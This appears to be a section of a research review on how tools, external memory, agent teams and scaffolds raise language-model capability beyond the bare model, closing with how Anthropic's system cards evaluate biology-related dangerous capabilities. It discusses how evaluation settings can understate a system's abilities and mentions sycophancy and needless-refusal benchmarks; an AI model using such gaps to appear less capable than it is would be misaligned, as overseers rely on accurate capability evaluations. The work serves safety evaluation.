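### What a tool adds

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) set out to prove that a code interpreter lets a language model do things it could not do in text. They start from an earlier result that a common form of reinforcement learning can only change the probabilities of outputs the original model could already produce. A model's support is the set of outputs with probability above zero. Since almost any output has some tiny probability, Lin and Xu also use the empirical support, the set of outputs with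 probability at least some threshold ε. Their theorem is that, for some ε and some family of problems, the text-only model's empirical support is a strict subset of the tool-using model's.

The proof that it is smaller uses a random oracle, an imaginary box that answers each new query with a random string of m bits and gives the same answer if the query is repeated. The task is to report the box's answer to a given query. A model with access to the box can query it and copy the result, while a model without access has to guess and is right with probability 2^(−m). If the string has 100 bits and the model with access succeeds half the time, the other model's chance is about 4 × 10^(−31), which leaves plenty of room for a threshold between the two.

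Lin and Xu argue that adding a tool loses nothing, because the model can always ignore the tool and write whatever the text-only model would have written. This argument is about the plain support and doesn't carry over to the empirical support. Suppose the text-only model writes a certain proof with probability 0.10. A model that calls the tool half the time might write the same proof with probability 0.05, so with a threshold of 0.08 the proof drops out of the empirical support. The oracle argument, however, doesn't work for the plain support, because a lucky guess has a probability above zero and so already belongs to it.

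The two halves of the proof therefore concern different quantities. This mismatch is easy to fix if both systems use the same network, as Lin and Xu assume in the second half, and if the network guesses uniformly over all strings. Outputs without a tool call are then equally likely in both systems, and no output with a guessed string has a probability above 2^(−m). Any threshold between 2^(−m) and the success rate of the model with the tool then works.

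Even the repaired theorem shows very little about computation, because the tool holds the answer, and any lookup table containing it would work as well as a random oracle. Lin and Xu describe the oracle as an idealisation of hash functions such as SHA-256, but SHA-256 is public, so a model could in principle compute it in a chain of thought. The theorem does capture the effect of access to information. If a database contains the positions of the lock, no result about the network's training rules out an agent looking them up.

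In their other argument, Lin and Xu count all the tokens a solution uses, including the prompt and the tool's input and output, and ask which strategies fit into a budget of B tokens. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, while a model that checks them in text has to write something about each one. So for some problems, the strategy fits the budget only with the tool.

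The proof is sound because it chooses the problem size after the budget. As worded, though, the theorem requires one size that works for every budget, which can't be right, since a large enough budget would cover the text version too. The input also has to be short. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of linear equations with a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, and putting its million entries in the prompt would use up most budgets. The example works if the matrix is in a file or if a short rule generates it.

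The lock is the strongest example for this argument. A log of 200 codes with 100 bits each is 20,000 bits and fits in a modern prompt. A text-only model has the method and lacks only the room to carry it out, because writing out the million or so steps of Gaussian elimination would take at least a million tokens. A program that performs the same steps takes only a few lines.

*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines which properties of a tool matter. A recurrent model reads its input one token at a time and stores its memory in an internal state of fixed size. With B bits it can be in at most 2^B different states, so it is a finite-state machine. If the tool also has finitely many states, commands and replies, a somewhat larger model can do without it. The larger model tracks the tool's state along with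 its own, which takes about log₂ M extra bits for a tool with M states. For example, a model needs about one extra bit to replace a tool that only records whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.

The result changes if the tool is an unlimited tape that the model can read, write and move along one cell at a time. The combined system is then Turing complete, so it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, given enough time and tape. For example, one small fixed model with the tape can check whether two strings of n bits are equal for every n, whereas a model without a tool needs at least 2^n states.

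Limiting a tool's memory does not by itself limit which problems it lets a system solve. Zubić and colleagues note that a tool with a single bit of state could answer an undecidable question about the input if nothing restricted how it set that bit, so the interface must be finite-state too. Their claim that finite tools add "(almost) nothing" applies only to the class of problems the system can solve in principle. A one-gigabyte disk has finitely many states, but a model would need about eight billion extra bits of internal state to replace it.

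### Memory outside the context

A transformer has a similar limit because its context, the text it can take in at once, has a maximum length. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) notes that any deterministic language model that reads strings of bounded length is equivalent to a finite-state machine. He then shows that adding an external memory removes this limit for an existing model, Google's 540-billion-parameter Flan-U-PaLM, without changing its weights.

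A Turing machine consists of a tape and a finite table of rules. At each step, the rule for the current state and the symbol under the machine's head gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A scaffold can imitate the machine by keeping the tape in memory and putting only the current state and symbol into the prompt. The model replies with the matching rule, and the scaffold updates the memory and prompts again. Schuurmans chose a universal machine, which can run any program written on its tape. It has only 15 states and 2 symbols, so the model has to get at most 30 cases right.

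This requires very little of the model, since a printed table with 30 rows could replace it. Nearly all of the computational power comes from the loop and the memory, so almost any model that reliably follows short instructions can be part of a universal system. Such a system still can't efficiently learn functions that no efficient algorithm can learn, because universality doesn't guarantee a short running time.

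*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) uses the model's own output as memory, in place of the external store in earlier work. The text acts as a circular queue, so the model later reads back the symbols it has written. This construction needs a chain of thought of unlimited length. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) separates the part of an agent that makes decisions from the memory it works on, and uses this separation to define a hierarchy of increasingly powerful agents.

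The result in *Neural Paging* (2026) holds only if the memory grows with the input and the retrieval mechanism satisfies an explicit assumption. The construction stores the tape in addressed blocks, and fetching the wrong block would make the simulation incorrect from that point on. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) distinguishes most clearly between model and agent. It shows that a fixed transformer with finite precision is not Turing complete, but an agent that uses such transformers to decide and execute, along with a memory and simple tools, is. *Position* (2026) argues that the Turing completeness of transformers relies heavily on context management, which the scaffold handles.

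No real system has unlimited memory, so strictly speaking every agent is a finite automaton, as is every laptop. This formal limit doesn't matter in practice, because even a bare model with a context of a million tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 can distinguish 10^(5,000,000) different texts. External memory matters because it lets an agent work on material that doesn't fit into its context and continue after the context has filled up.

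### Bounds on several instances

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2025) studies teams in which every agent is an instance of the same transformer. Each of w agents receives an equal share of an input of length N, writes a chain of thought and exchanges single tokens with other agents. The paper measures the total number of steps, the length of the longest sequence of dependent steps (roughly the waiting time) and the number of messages.

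Their most general result is that one agent can do the work of any team in the same total number of steps, up to a constant factor. The single agent takes the team's turns one after another and labels each step with the agent it belongs to. Extra instances therefore don't let a system compute anything that a single instance with a long enough chain could not. But the single instance needs a context large enough for the whole input and all the agents' notes. A team can do the same work with smaller contexts, and sometimes faster.

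How much faster depends on the task. The bounds below leave out constant factors.

| Task | Total steps | Waiting time | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one entry in a list | w | constant | constant |
| Track a state through N changes | N | N/w + log w | w |
| Follow k links between facts | at most w × k | k | k |

Parity, or whether a string has an even or odd number of ones, is the simplest case of tracking a state. If four agents split the string 11100100 equally, they get the pieces 11, 10, 01 and 00. Each agent records 0 if its piece has an even number of ones and 1 if it has an odd number, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0. The first agent sends its result to the second, which combines 0 and 1 into 1. At the same time, the third sends its result to the fourth, which combines 1 and 0 into 1. The second agent then sends its 1 to the fourth, which combines the two 1s into 0. This is correct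 because the string has four ones.

With 1,024 bits and 32 agents, each agent goes through 32 bits, and five rounds of combining follow. That makes about 37 steps of waiting instead of 1,024. The total work doesn't shrink, because any team needs on the order of N steps for parity, and the number of messages has to grow with the number of agents. (In He and colleagues' main setting, a single pass could compute this parity. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use a more restricted transformer, in which each attention head looks at only one position.)

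For some tasks, a larger team saves no time. To find the boss of George's friend, a team must first find the friend and then look up the friend's boss. If a different agent holds each fact, a chain of k links takes about k rounds of messages, however many agents take part. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that a team can't save time without communicating. If a constant number of messages is enough however finely the input is split, a single agent can do the task in a constant number of steps.

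Computing parity takes far more agents if they vote than if they combine partial results. If every agent sees the whole string, writes a chain of about log N tokens and votes, computing parity without errors takes at least 2^(kN^c) agents, where k and c are positive constants and c depends on the transformer's layers and heads. With the same waiting time, N agents are enough if they combine partial results. The proof of the lower bound turns each voter into a circuit of AND and OR gates, puts a majority gate on top and applies a known lower bound for such circuits.

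This bound is unsuitable for a real team of voters. Its exponent c is 1/(4d), where d is the circuit depth. With d = 5 and N equal to a million bits, N^c is only about 2, far smaller than a correction term in the proof that grows with the square of log N. The bound also requires perfect accuracy, although Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conjecture that it extends to voters that are good but imperfect. It doesn't cover voters who write chains as long as the string, since any one of them could compute the parity alone.

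### Possible computations and trained behaviour

Because He and colleagues' ceiling doesn't depend on training, a developer can use it in an inability argument if the deployed system has a small, fixed number of passes and only shallow tools. The positive results are weaker because they show only that suitable weights, prompts or protocols exist. This removes a reason to think that an agent can't do something but doesn't show that it can. Zubić and colleagues write that their results concern exact expressivity, "not learnability or empirical performance". *Planning with Transformers* (2026) relays a similar objection to earlier proofs that chains of thought make transformers Turing complete: they assume an unrealistic form of attention and don't guarantee that training would find the weights. Schuurmans avoids this objection by using a model that Google had already trained, but he had to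 design the prompts for it.

The experiments on word problems show that trained models can fall far short of what is possible. For one of the groups, a shallow circuit solves the problem, but the small transformers without a chain got only a quarter of the answers right at length 128 because training didn't find that circuit. In another experiment, models were trained to write down only every second running product, or fewer. Four layers can follow about 30 elements in one pass, so a shorter chain should have been enough, but only the models that wrote down every product learned the task.

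The same is true of much larger models that can reason at length. To solve the version in words, a model only has to look up each rotation in a table in the prompt and write down the new orientation. Qwen3-32B, with its full chain of thought, solved 62% of the problems with four rotations and 29% of those with eight.

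## Experiments comparing bare models with systems built on them

The theorems do not establish what trained models do with extra steps and tools. An experiment can test this by keeping the weights fixed and changing only the system around them, though many studies change several things at once. Singhal and colleagues ran the most informative comparison for a function that gradient training fails to learn. One of their 13 tasks was the parity of 10 secret positions among 100 bits.

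### Searching for a program

Their procedure, LLM-PV (for "propose and verify"), works as follows:

1. A prompt shows the model 100 of the strings with their labels and asks for a concise Python function that reproduces the labels. It doesn't mention parity, and it rules out trainable models.
2. The model answers the same prompt up to five times. No attempt has access to the results of another.
3. An interpreter runs the functions and discards duplicates and any that crash or return nothing.
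4. The procedure keeps the function with the fewest errors on the other 100 strings, which the model has not seen.

The team then scored that function on 10,000 new strings.

Singhal and colleagues prove a guarantee for this procedure. Let p be the probability that one attempt gives a function with an error of at most ε, k the number of attempts and m the number of held-out strings. If k is at least log(δ/2)/log(1 − p), then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen function has an error of at most ε + 2√(log(4k/δ)/(2m)). With five attempts, 100 held-out strings and δ = 0.05, p must be at least 0.52 and the square-root term is 0.35. Even if a model has a 52% chance of finding the exact rule on each attempt, the guaranteed accuracy is only 65%, with 95% probability.

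The guarantee is this loose because it covers every kind of function. For parity, the check on held-out strings is far more reliable than the guarantee implies, since a wrong subset matches all 100 labels with probability about 2^(−100). The condition on p is harder to meet, because the check can only recognise a right answer and the model has to produce one within a few attempts.

### The ten-position parity in numbers

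Each label rules out about half of the remaining subsets, so 50 examples would identify the right one of the 1.7 × 10^13 candidates about 98% of the time. The examples therefore contain enough information, and the task is difficult because of the computation it requires.

Singhal and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of examples needed for gradient training. The bound applies to a form of SGD that changes one weight at a time and receives each example's gradient for that weight rounded to b bits. To get the error down to 1/4 with probability at least 5/6, whatever the secret subset is, this learner needs on the order of √N/2^b fresh examples, where N is the number of possible subsets.

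The square root comes from translating rounded gradients into statistical queries. If training uses q examples, about q × 2^b noisy averages can replace the gradients, provided each is about as accurate as an average over q × 2^b examples. Because different parities are uncorrelated, telling parity labels from coin flips takes at least about N/(q × 2^b) averages of that accuracy. So q × 2^b must be at least about N/(q × 2^b), which makes it at least about √N.

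The paper doesn't specify the constant in front of the bound. If it were 1, the minimum number of examples would be:

| Bits per gradient | 10 secret positions | 50 secret positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million | 1.6 × 10^14 |
| 8 | 16,000 | 1.2 × 10^12 |
| 16 | 63 | 4.8 × 10^9 |
| 32 | less than 1 | 74,000 |

The fine-tuning runs used 16-bit numbers, for which the bound is about 63 examples. The networks had 200, so the bound doesn't explain why they failed. Its assumptions also differ from the experiment, where training changed many weights at once and reused the same examples many times. The bound would be much stronger with 50 secret positions, but with 10, the evidence that these networks can't learn the rule comes from the experiment.

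Gaussian elimination avoids the problem, using about 100 examples and a million bit operations. It treats each of the 100 positions as an unknown that is 1 if the position counts and 0 if it doesn't, and each labelled string as an equation. 100 random equations determine every unknown only about 29% of the time, but otherwise they usually leave just two or four candidates, and the correct one is recognizable because it has only ten positions. Brute force would also work at this size, since a program that checked a billion subsets a second could check every ten-position subset in about five hours.

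GPT-5-Thinking found the efficient method by itself. In a reasoning trace that Singhal and colleagues published, it wrote the ten-position task as linear equations modulo 2 and solved them.

### What each contrast isolates

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for five of the tasks, all with inputs of length 100. In the cellular automaton task, a fixed local rule first updates every bit from its neighbours, and the label is the parity of the result. In the prime tasks, the label is whether a 100-digit number is prime, or whether the number plus 47 is prime. For the fine-tuned networks, the table shows the best of three.

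| Method | Secret 10-bit parity | Cellular automaton parity | Prime | Prime after adding 47 | SHA-256 parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned networks, 1 to 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 50.8 | 58.9 | 60.3 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5-Thinking with tools, labelling directly | 79.0 | 46.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 46.0 |
| MLAgentBench scaffold, GPT-5-Thinking with tools | 50.1 | 50.0 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 49.9 |
| AIDE-ML scaffold, GPT-5-Thinking with tools | 49.2 | 50.2 | 55.5 | 49.7 | 50.8 |
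| LLM-PV, GPT-5-Thinking without tools | 50.4 | 50.2 | 52.9 | 64.0 | 50.2 |
| LLM-PV, GPT-5-Thinking with tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80.6 | 50.1 |

The networks did no better than chance on the secret parity, even though the team chose the fine-tuning settings by their test scores, which if anything inflates the results. More data didn't help either. A network with 75 million parameters learned 100,000 examples almost perfectly but scored 50.7% on new strings. With strings of only 20 bits, 100,000 examples were nearly a tenth of all possible strings, and it still scored only 53.9%.

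The last two rows of the table best isolate the effect of tools, because they use the same model, prompt, number of attempts and selection method. But even the version "without tools" is more than a bare model, since an interpreter runs its candidates and picks the best. It just can't run code on the examples before it proposes a function. For the secret parity, checking this version's candidates on held-out strings was useless, because none of them was right. The comparison doesn't rule out that the model could find the subset by writing out its reasoning, because Singhal and colleagues capped the output at 20,000 tokens, far too few for a million steps.

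GPT-5-Thinking reached 79% accuracy when it had tools but had to label each of 100 test strings directly, with a separate run for each string. If each run either found the rule or guessed, about 58% of the runs found it. At that rate, five attempts would find the rule at least once about 99% of the time, so repetition and selection could explain the whole gap between 79% and 100%. Singhal and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the kind of output requested, arguing that the model should be asked for a rule rather than labels. The cellular automaton results support their explanation better, because direct labelling stayed at chance there even though the model had the same tools.

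The two general agent scaffolds are a warning to evaluators. MLAgentBench and AIDE-ML also ran GPT-5-Thinking with tools, but they search through standard machine-learning workflows and return a trained predictor, so they run into the same difficulty as the networks. An evaluator who had tested the model only in these scaffolds would have concluded that it can't find a secret parity. (Some of MLAgentBench's scores are near 33%, well below what a coin would get, which suggests that some of its runs simply failed.)

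The small networks and the full system are much harder to compare, because they also differ in size and pretraining. The team didn't fine-tune GPT-5-Thinking on the examples or give the small models an interpreter. Three open models with 30 to 33 billion parameters also stayed at chance in LLM-PV, but they had no tools. We therefore can't tell how capable a model has to be before an interpreter lets it succeed. Gemini-3.1-Pro with tools also got 100% on the secret parity, so the result isn't specific to one developer's model.

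The last two columns indicate where this kind of search stops working. Both rules are short programs, but the model has to propose them itself. With parity, it only has to guess the kind of rule, and elimination then computes the positions. Singhal and colleagues expect good proposals to become less likely as programs get longer or less familiar. A developer could hardly base a safety claim on this expected decline, because anyone who knows or suspects the rule can put it in the prompt.

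### Constraint problems with and without Python

Parity is an extreme case, chosen because networks fail on it. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how access to an interpreter affects models' performance on 329 combinatorial problems of 39 types, such as placing queens on a chessboard, scheduling groups of golfers or constructing graphs with given properties. The model had to give a valid solution or report correctly that none exists, and a solver checked the answer. With tools, the model could run Python for up to eight rounds, with general-purpose constraint solvers installed. The table shows seven of the twelve models.

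| Model | Without Python (%) | With Python (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 | 36.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 18.5 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5 | 31.9 |

Claude 4.6 Sonnet came eleventh out of twelve without Python and fourth with it. A developer who judged the system by the bare model would have badly underestimated it. But Sonnet's 18.5% score without Python is not a fair measure of its reasoning, because Pati and colleagues ran it without extended thinking. Always answering "no solution" would have scored 30.7%. Sonnet was right about whether a solution exists in 72% of cases but usually failed to produce a valid one. Pati and colleagues conclude that tools can partly replace inference-time reasoning. GPT-5.5's smaller gain fits that conclusion.

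Access to Python raised scores by an average of 28 percentage points for the six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and by about 20 points across all twelve models. Some models gained nothing. On an easier set of problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 82.7% to 71.8% when it had Python. An interpreter helps only if the model can translate the problem into code, correct its mistakes and submit an answer in time.

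The number of rounds also affects scores. When Pati and colleagues replayed recorded runs but stopped them after four rounds, some models lost up to 37 points. The replay probably exaggerates the loss, because a model that knew about the shorter limit might have planned better. Still, an evaluation that allows few tool calls could miss capabilities that a system has.

Several of these problem types, such as colouring graphs or finding large cliques, are NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. Yet the reference solver needed only 2.5 seconds for the median problem. An argument that a system cannot do a task can therefore fail even if the task is hard for all known algorithms, because only the worst instances may be hard, and the ones people care about may be easy.

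### Small teams and larger models

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a team built from an 8-billion-parameter model with a single model four times as large. One instance, the orchestrator, plans the work and hands tasks to three others, which search the web, run Python or read files. All the models are from the Qwen3 family. The table covers GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that need web pages, files and several steps, and the mathematics competition AIME. The single models and the orchestrator ran with thinking enabled.

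| System | GAIA (%) | AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model alone | 8.5 | 36.7 |
| 8B model with tools | 21.8 | 40.0 |
| 8B team with tools | 23.0 | 55.0 |
| 32B model alone | 11.5 | 45.0 |
| 32B model with tools | 23.0 | 45.0 |

On GAIA, almost all of the gain comes from the tools, and the team adds about one point. The smaller model with tools scores roughly twice as high as the larger one without them, so we could infer little about what a system can do on such tasks from a limit on model size. On AIME, the team scores 15 points higher than the same model with tools. The AIME scores are all multiples of one sixtieth, so the team's lead over the larger model is probably six answers. The team also kept its intermediate results in a structured memory, which the single models didn't have, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the division of labour.

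Most of the team's ability seems to depend on the orchestrator. Without thinking, the team scored only 12.7% on GAIA and 20.0% on AIME. When the orchestrator used thinking, increasing the size of the other instances from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters raised the GAIA score only from 23.0% to 23.6%. The team also did better with fewer tokens, using about 9,000 to 12,000 per question, compared with 19,500 for the 8B model with thinking and direct access to the tools.

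### Teams under an equal budget

Many comparisons favour teams of model instances over a single instance because the teams write more text. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) removed this advantage by giving single models and teams the same limit on thinking tokens. It tested Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models on questions that require several facts in sequence. The five kinds of team tested included a pipeline that splits the question into steps, a debate and an ensemble with a judge.

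With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single models averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team 38.8%. With 10,000, the averages were nearly equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. With 100, the teams led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because the models barely reason at that budget. They also count systems as equal when their confidence intervals overlap, as with debate using Gemini 2.5 Pro and the standard single model, which scored 45.8% and 42.8% on one of the two datasets at the highest budget.

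None of these systems had tools, so the results don't conflict with those of Żywot and colleagues. They suggest that when a team without tools does better than one instance, the extra text often explains the advantage. The equal-budget comparison helps explain where a team's advantage comes from, but it doesn't limit what a deployed team can do, because such a team usually has no reason to keep to a single instance's budget.

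### Information and computation

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument that a single agent should do at least as well as a team. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context that the single agent has, and M the messages that team members pass on. The messages are computed from the context, so M = g(C), possibly with some randomness. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then gives I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much information one quantity contains about another. The messages therefore contain at most as much information about the answer as the context does.

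The lowest possible error in predicting the answer from C is also no higher than it is from M. An agent with C could generate M itself and apply any rule that predicts the answer from M, and it would make the same errors.

This is correct, but "lowest possible" refers to all prediction rules, including those that no model could carry out. In the lock example, the log of codes determines the ten secret positions, so a list of those positions adds no information. The list still helps a model judge a new code, because the model can count the ones at those positions instead of first solving a linear system to find them. The inequality doesn't rule out this kind of computational help. A calculator is useful in the same way, even though a product contains no information that its two factors don't.

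The argument also assumes that everything the team knows comes from C. That assumption fails when one instance searches the web or reads a file the single agent has never opened.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues showed that one agent can do any team's work in about the same total number of steps. This result is a better basis for Tran and Kiela's finding because it counts computation. It assumes that everything fits in a single context and that the model uses that context well. Tran and Kiela tested what happens when the second assumption fails by replacing a share of the context's tokens with random ones and giving Qwen3-30B a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens. The single model was ahead when 30% of the tokens were replaced, but the step-by-step team was clearly better at 70%.

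A single model can often take over the roles of a team of agents. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, rewrote three small teams as single calls to GPT-4o-mini, with each member's job as a section of the answer. The single calls used 54% fewer tokens on average. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on school mathematics and rose from 84% to 88% on questions about several documents. The third benchmark, on programming, is weak evidence because its test checked only whether the code was valid Python. According to Li, a team cannot be converted this way if its members need independent samples, private information or different underlying models. LLM-PV depends on independent attempts, so Li's method cannot convert it.

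### Scaffolds and safety benchmarks

The experiments described so far measure what a system can do. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether a scaffold also changes how safely a model answers. Gringras registered the design in advance and scored 60,112 answers from six models on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds: ReAct, which alternates reasoning and acting; a multi-agent scaffold; and map-reduce, which splits a question into parts for separate calls and then combines the results.

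ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for calling them equivalent to direct answers. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of this decrease seems to have occurred because map-reduce usually removed the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question, so the separate calls had to answer an open question. Even without this scaffold, switching the same items from multiple choice to open answers changed scores by about 5 to 20 points.

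Results vary widely around the averages. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Overall, scaffold choice explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, while benchmark choice explained 15.1%. The 0.5% figure understates how much scaffolds matter, because effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. Gringras recommends testing each configuration that a developer intends to deploy.

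In a blog post with earlier figures, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras reports getting three of five registered predictions about the direction of effects wrong and discovering the role of the answer format by accident. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, although the map-reduce result holds when that model is excluded.

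The study has limited weight in inability arguments because it measures how models answer questions about bias or flattery, and its scaffolds gave them no new means of causing harm. A developer couldn't use the near-zero averages as evidence that a scaffold leaves dangerous capabilities unchanged.

### Scaffold gains on newer models

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (both from April 2026), on the same GAIA questions with three scaffolds: ReAct; a planner, an actor and a rater; and a plan followed by its execution. The study's registered prediction, that scaffolds would matter less as models improved, failed. On the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points for Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, and by 6 points for GPT-5.5.

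The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software defect spoiled, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The ReAct scaffold also had a web browser where the others had a search tool, so the gap isn't due to the scaffold's structure alone. Starace ran all models with reasoning switched off, so it's unclear how much the scaffolds would add for a model that already plans at length before acting.

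Results on coding are mixed. SWE-bench tests whether a system can fix reported problems in real software projects. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) looks at models that appear on its leaderboard with at least two scaffolds and finds a median gap of 15.6 points between the best and worst scaffolds. Repeated submissions of the same model and scaffold differ by a median of 5.4 points, so part of the gap is noise or unrecorded changes. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a narrower range for newer models. Scores range from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Scores near the top have less room to vary, which may explain some of the narrowing.

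*Harness Engineering* (2026) notes that a deliberately minimal scaffold reaches about 74% on a version of the same benchmark. Even a minimal scaffold runs the model in a loop and executes its commands. Without a scaffold, the model can't run a test or open a file, so the score isn't evidence that the model does nearly everything alone. These studies compare one system with another, so a small difference between scaffolds is compatible with a very large difference between a system and the bare model.

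Different scaffolds also solve different tasks, which average scores don't show. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that changing the scaffold can alter which tasks a system solves without raising its overall score. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports results on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research from its code. With both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each task was solved by at least one scaffold. Choosing the best scaffold for each task after the fact overstates what a single agent would achieve, and some of the extra successes may be luck. But someone with a particular harmful goal can try several scaffolds and keep the one that works, so an evaluator who wants to show that a model can't do something has to consider the best result on each task as well as the best average.

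## How developers evaluate capability beyond the bare model

A developer can't test a set of weights without building some system around them. Someone has to set a task, pick a version of the model, supply a scaffold and tools, limit the tokens and the number of attempts, and decide what score would be worrying. The result applies to that combination, and changing any of these choices can change it.

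A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes some tests in enough detail to show each of these choices. The two products share weights. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted users, with some of those safeguards relaxed.

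### One test and its settings

In a test by the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, the model gets RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment that Dyno doesn't describe. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Anthropic treats the result as an early sign of whether a model could help design new biological agents.

Dyno hasn't published the data, so a model can't have learned the answers in training, which is a danger with public tests. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.6 did well on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition even without a chain of thought, although most of the problems take experienced people at least ten minutes. Anthropic attributes this to leaked test material rather than strong reasoning inside the network.

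For the RNA test, Mythos 5.1 worked in a closed environment with a graphics processor and the usual scientific Python libraries. It could use up to two hours of tool calls and one million tokens, and it made eight separate attempts. Dyno had given the task to 57 people with experience in machine learning for biology, who were told to spend at most two to three hours on it. Anthropic set two levels of concern. A model reaches the lower one if its average score beats three quarters of these people, and the higher one if it beats the best of them.

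Mythos 5.1 reached the lower level for both prediction and design. One of its eight attempts predicted better than the best person, so it would have reached the higher level for prediction if Anthropic had counted the best attempt instead of the average. The best attempt is the right measure for users who can check predictions against measured sequences, because they can run the model many times and keep the best result, while the average is right for users who have to trust a single run.

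Developers often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, without safeguards, because refusals can hide an ability. Anthropic describes running without the released safeguards as standard in cybersecurity evaluations. It used the final Mythos 5.1 for the RNA test, but the experts who probed the model for help with weapons generally used an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. They found the model too optimistic and poor at judging its own plans, and Anthropic suspects that these faults are somewhat worse in the snapshot than in the final model. Testing the snapshot therefore avoids underestimates caused by refusals, but its faults may still lead developers to underestimate the final model.

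Even the test software can change a result. Anthropic updated its software for a virology quiz so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful. That seems right, but it implies that a gap of three or four points between two models on this quiz doesn't mean much either.

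Readers also need an accurate description of the test settings. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 changed the reported token budget for one test from one million to unlimited. The score stayed the same, but it now described a system that could use far more tokens. Anthropic (2026) also corrected the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had described a grading change that the published runs of one benchmark didn't yet include.

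### More time, more tools and earlier attempts

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports what happened when Anthropic varied the resources in the RNA test and in a test on adeno-associated viruses, harmless viruses that carry DNA in gene therapy. In the virus test, the model estimates how likely each of 1,000 modified versions of the virus's protein shell is to assemble correctly.

| Test | Time for tool calls | Tokens | Extra material |
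|---|---|---|---|
| RNA, standard | 2 hours | 1 million | none |
| RNA, with earlier attempts | 24 hours | 2 million | eight graded reports by an earlier model |
| Virus shell, "reasoning only" | 24 hours | 2 million | none |
| Virus shell, with a protein model | 24 hours | 2 million | ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences |
| Virus shell, train your own | 24 hours | 2 million | public protein sequences |

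With the earlier reports, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure of the RNA test. Its predecessors had improved on most measures, but not on prediction across all sequences. This setting is closer to an agent with memory. But Anthropic also gave the model more time and tokens, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the reports.

In the virus-shell test, the threshold for concern was a model without ESM-2 beating a simple use of ESM-2, which Mythos 5.1 did. The label "reasoning only" can mislead, because the model still had a powerful graphics processor, machine-learning libraries and a day to run its own programs. The score therefore measures an agent and is little evidence of what the bare model could do. The ranking of models also depended on the material provided, with Mythos 5.1 best when there was no extra material and Opus 5 slightly better when the training sequences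 included some from a related virus.

In one case from the February report, whether a model passed a threshold depended on the scaffold. The task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that does the heavy arithmetic on a chip. Anthropic had set the threshold at a 300-fold speedup, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with a new scaffold. This was more than twice its result in the standard setup, so that result must have been below 214-fold and missed the threshold. Anthropic concluded that the available tooling was at least partly holding the model back.

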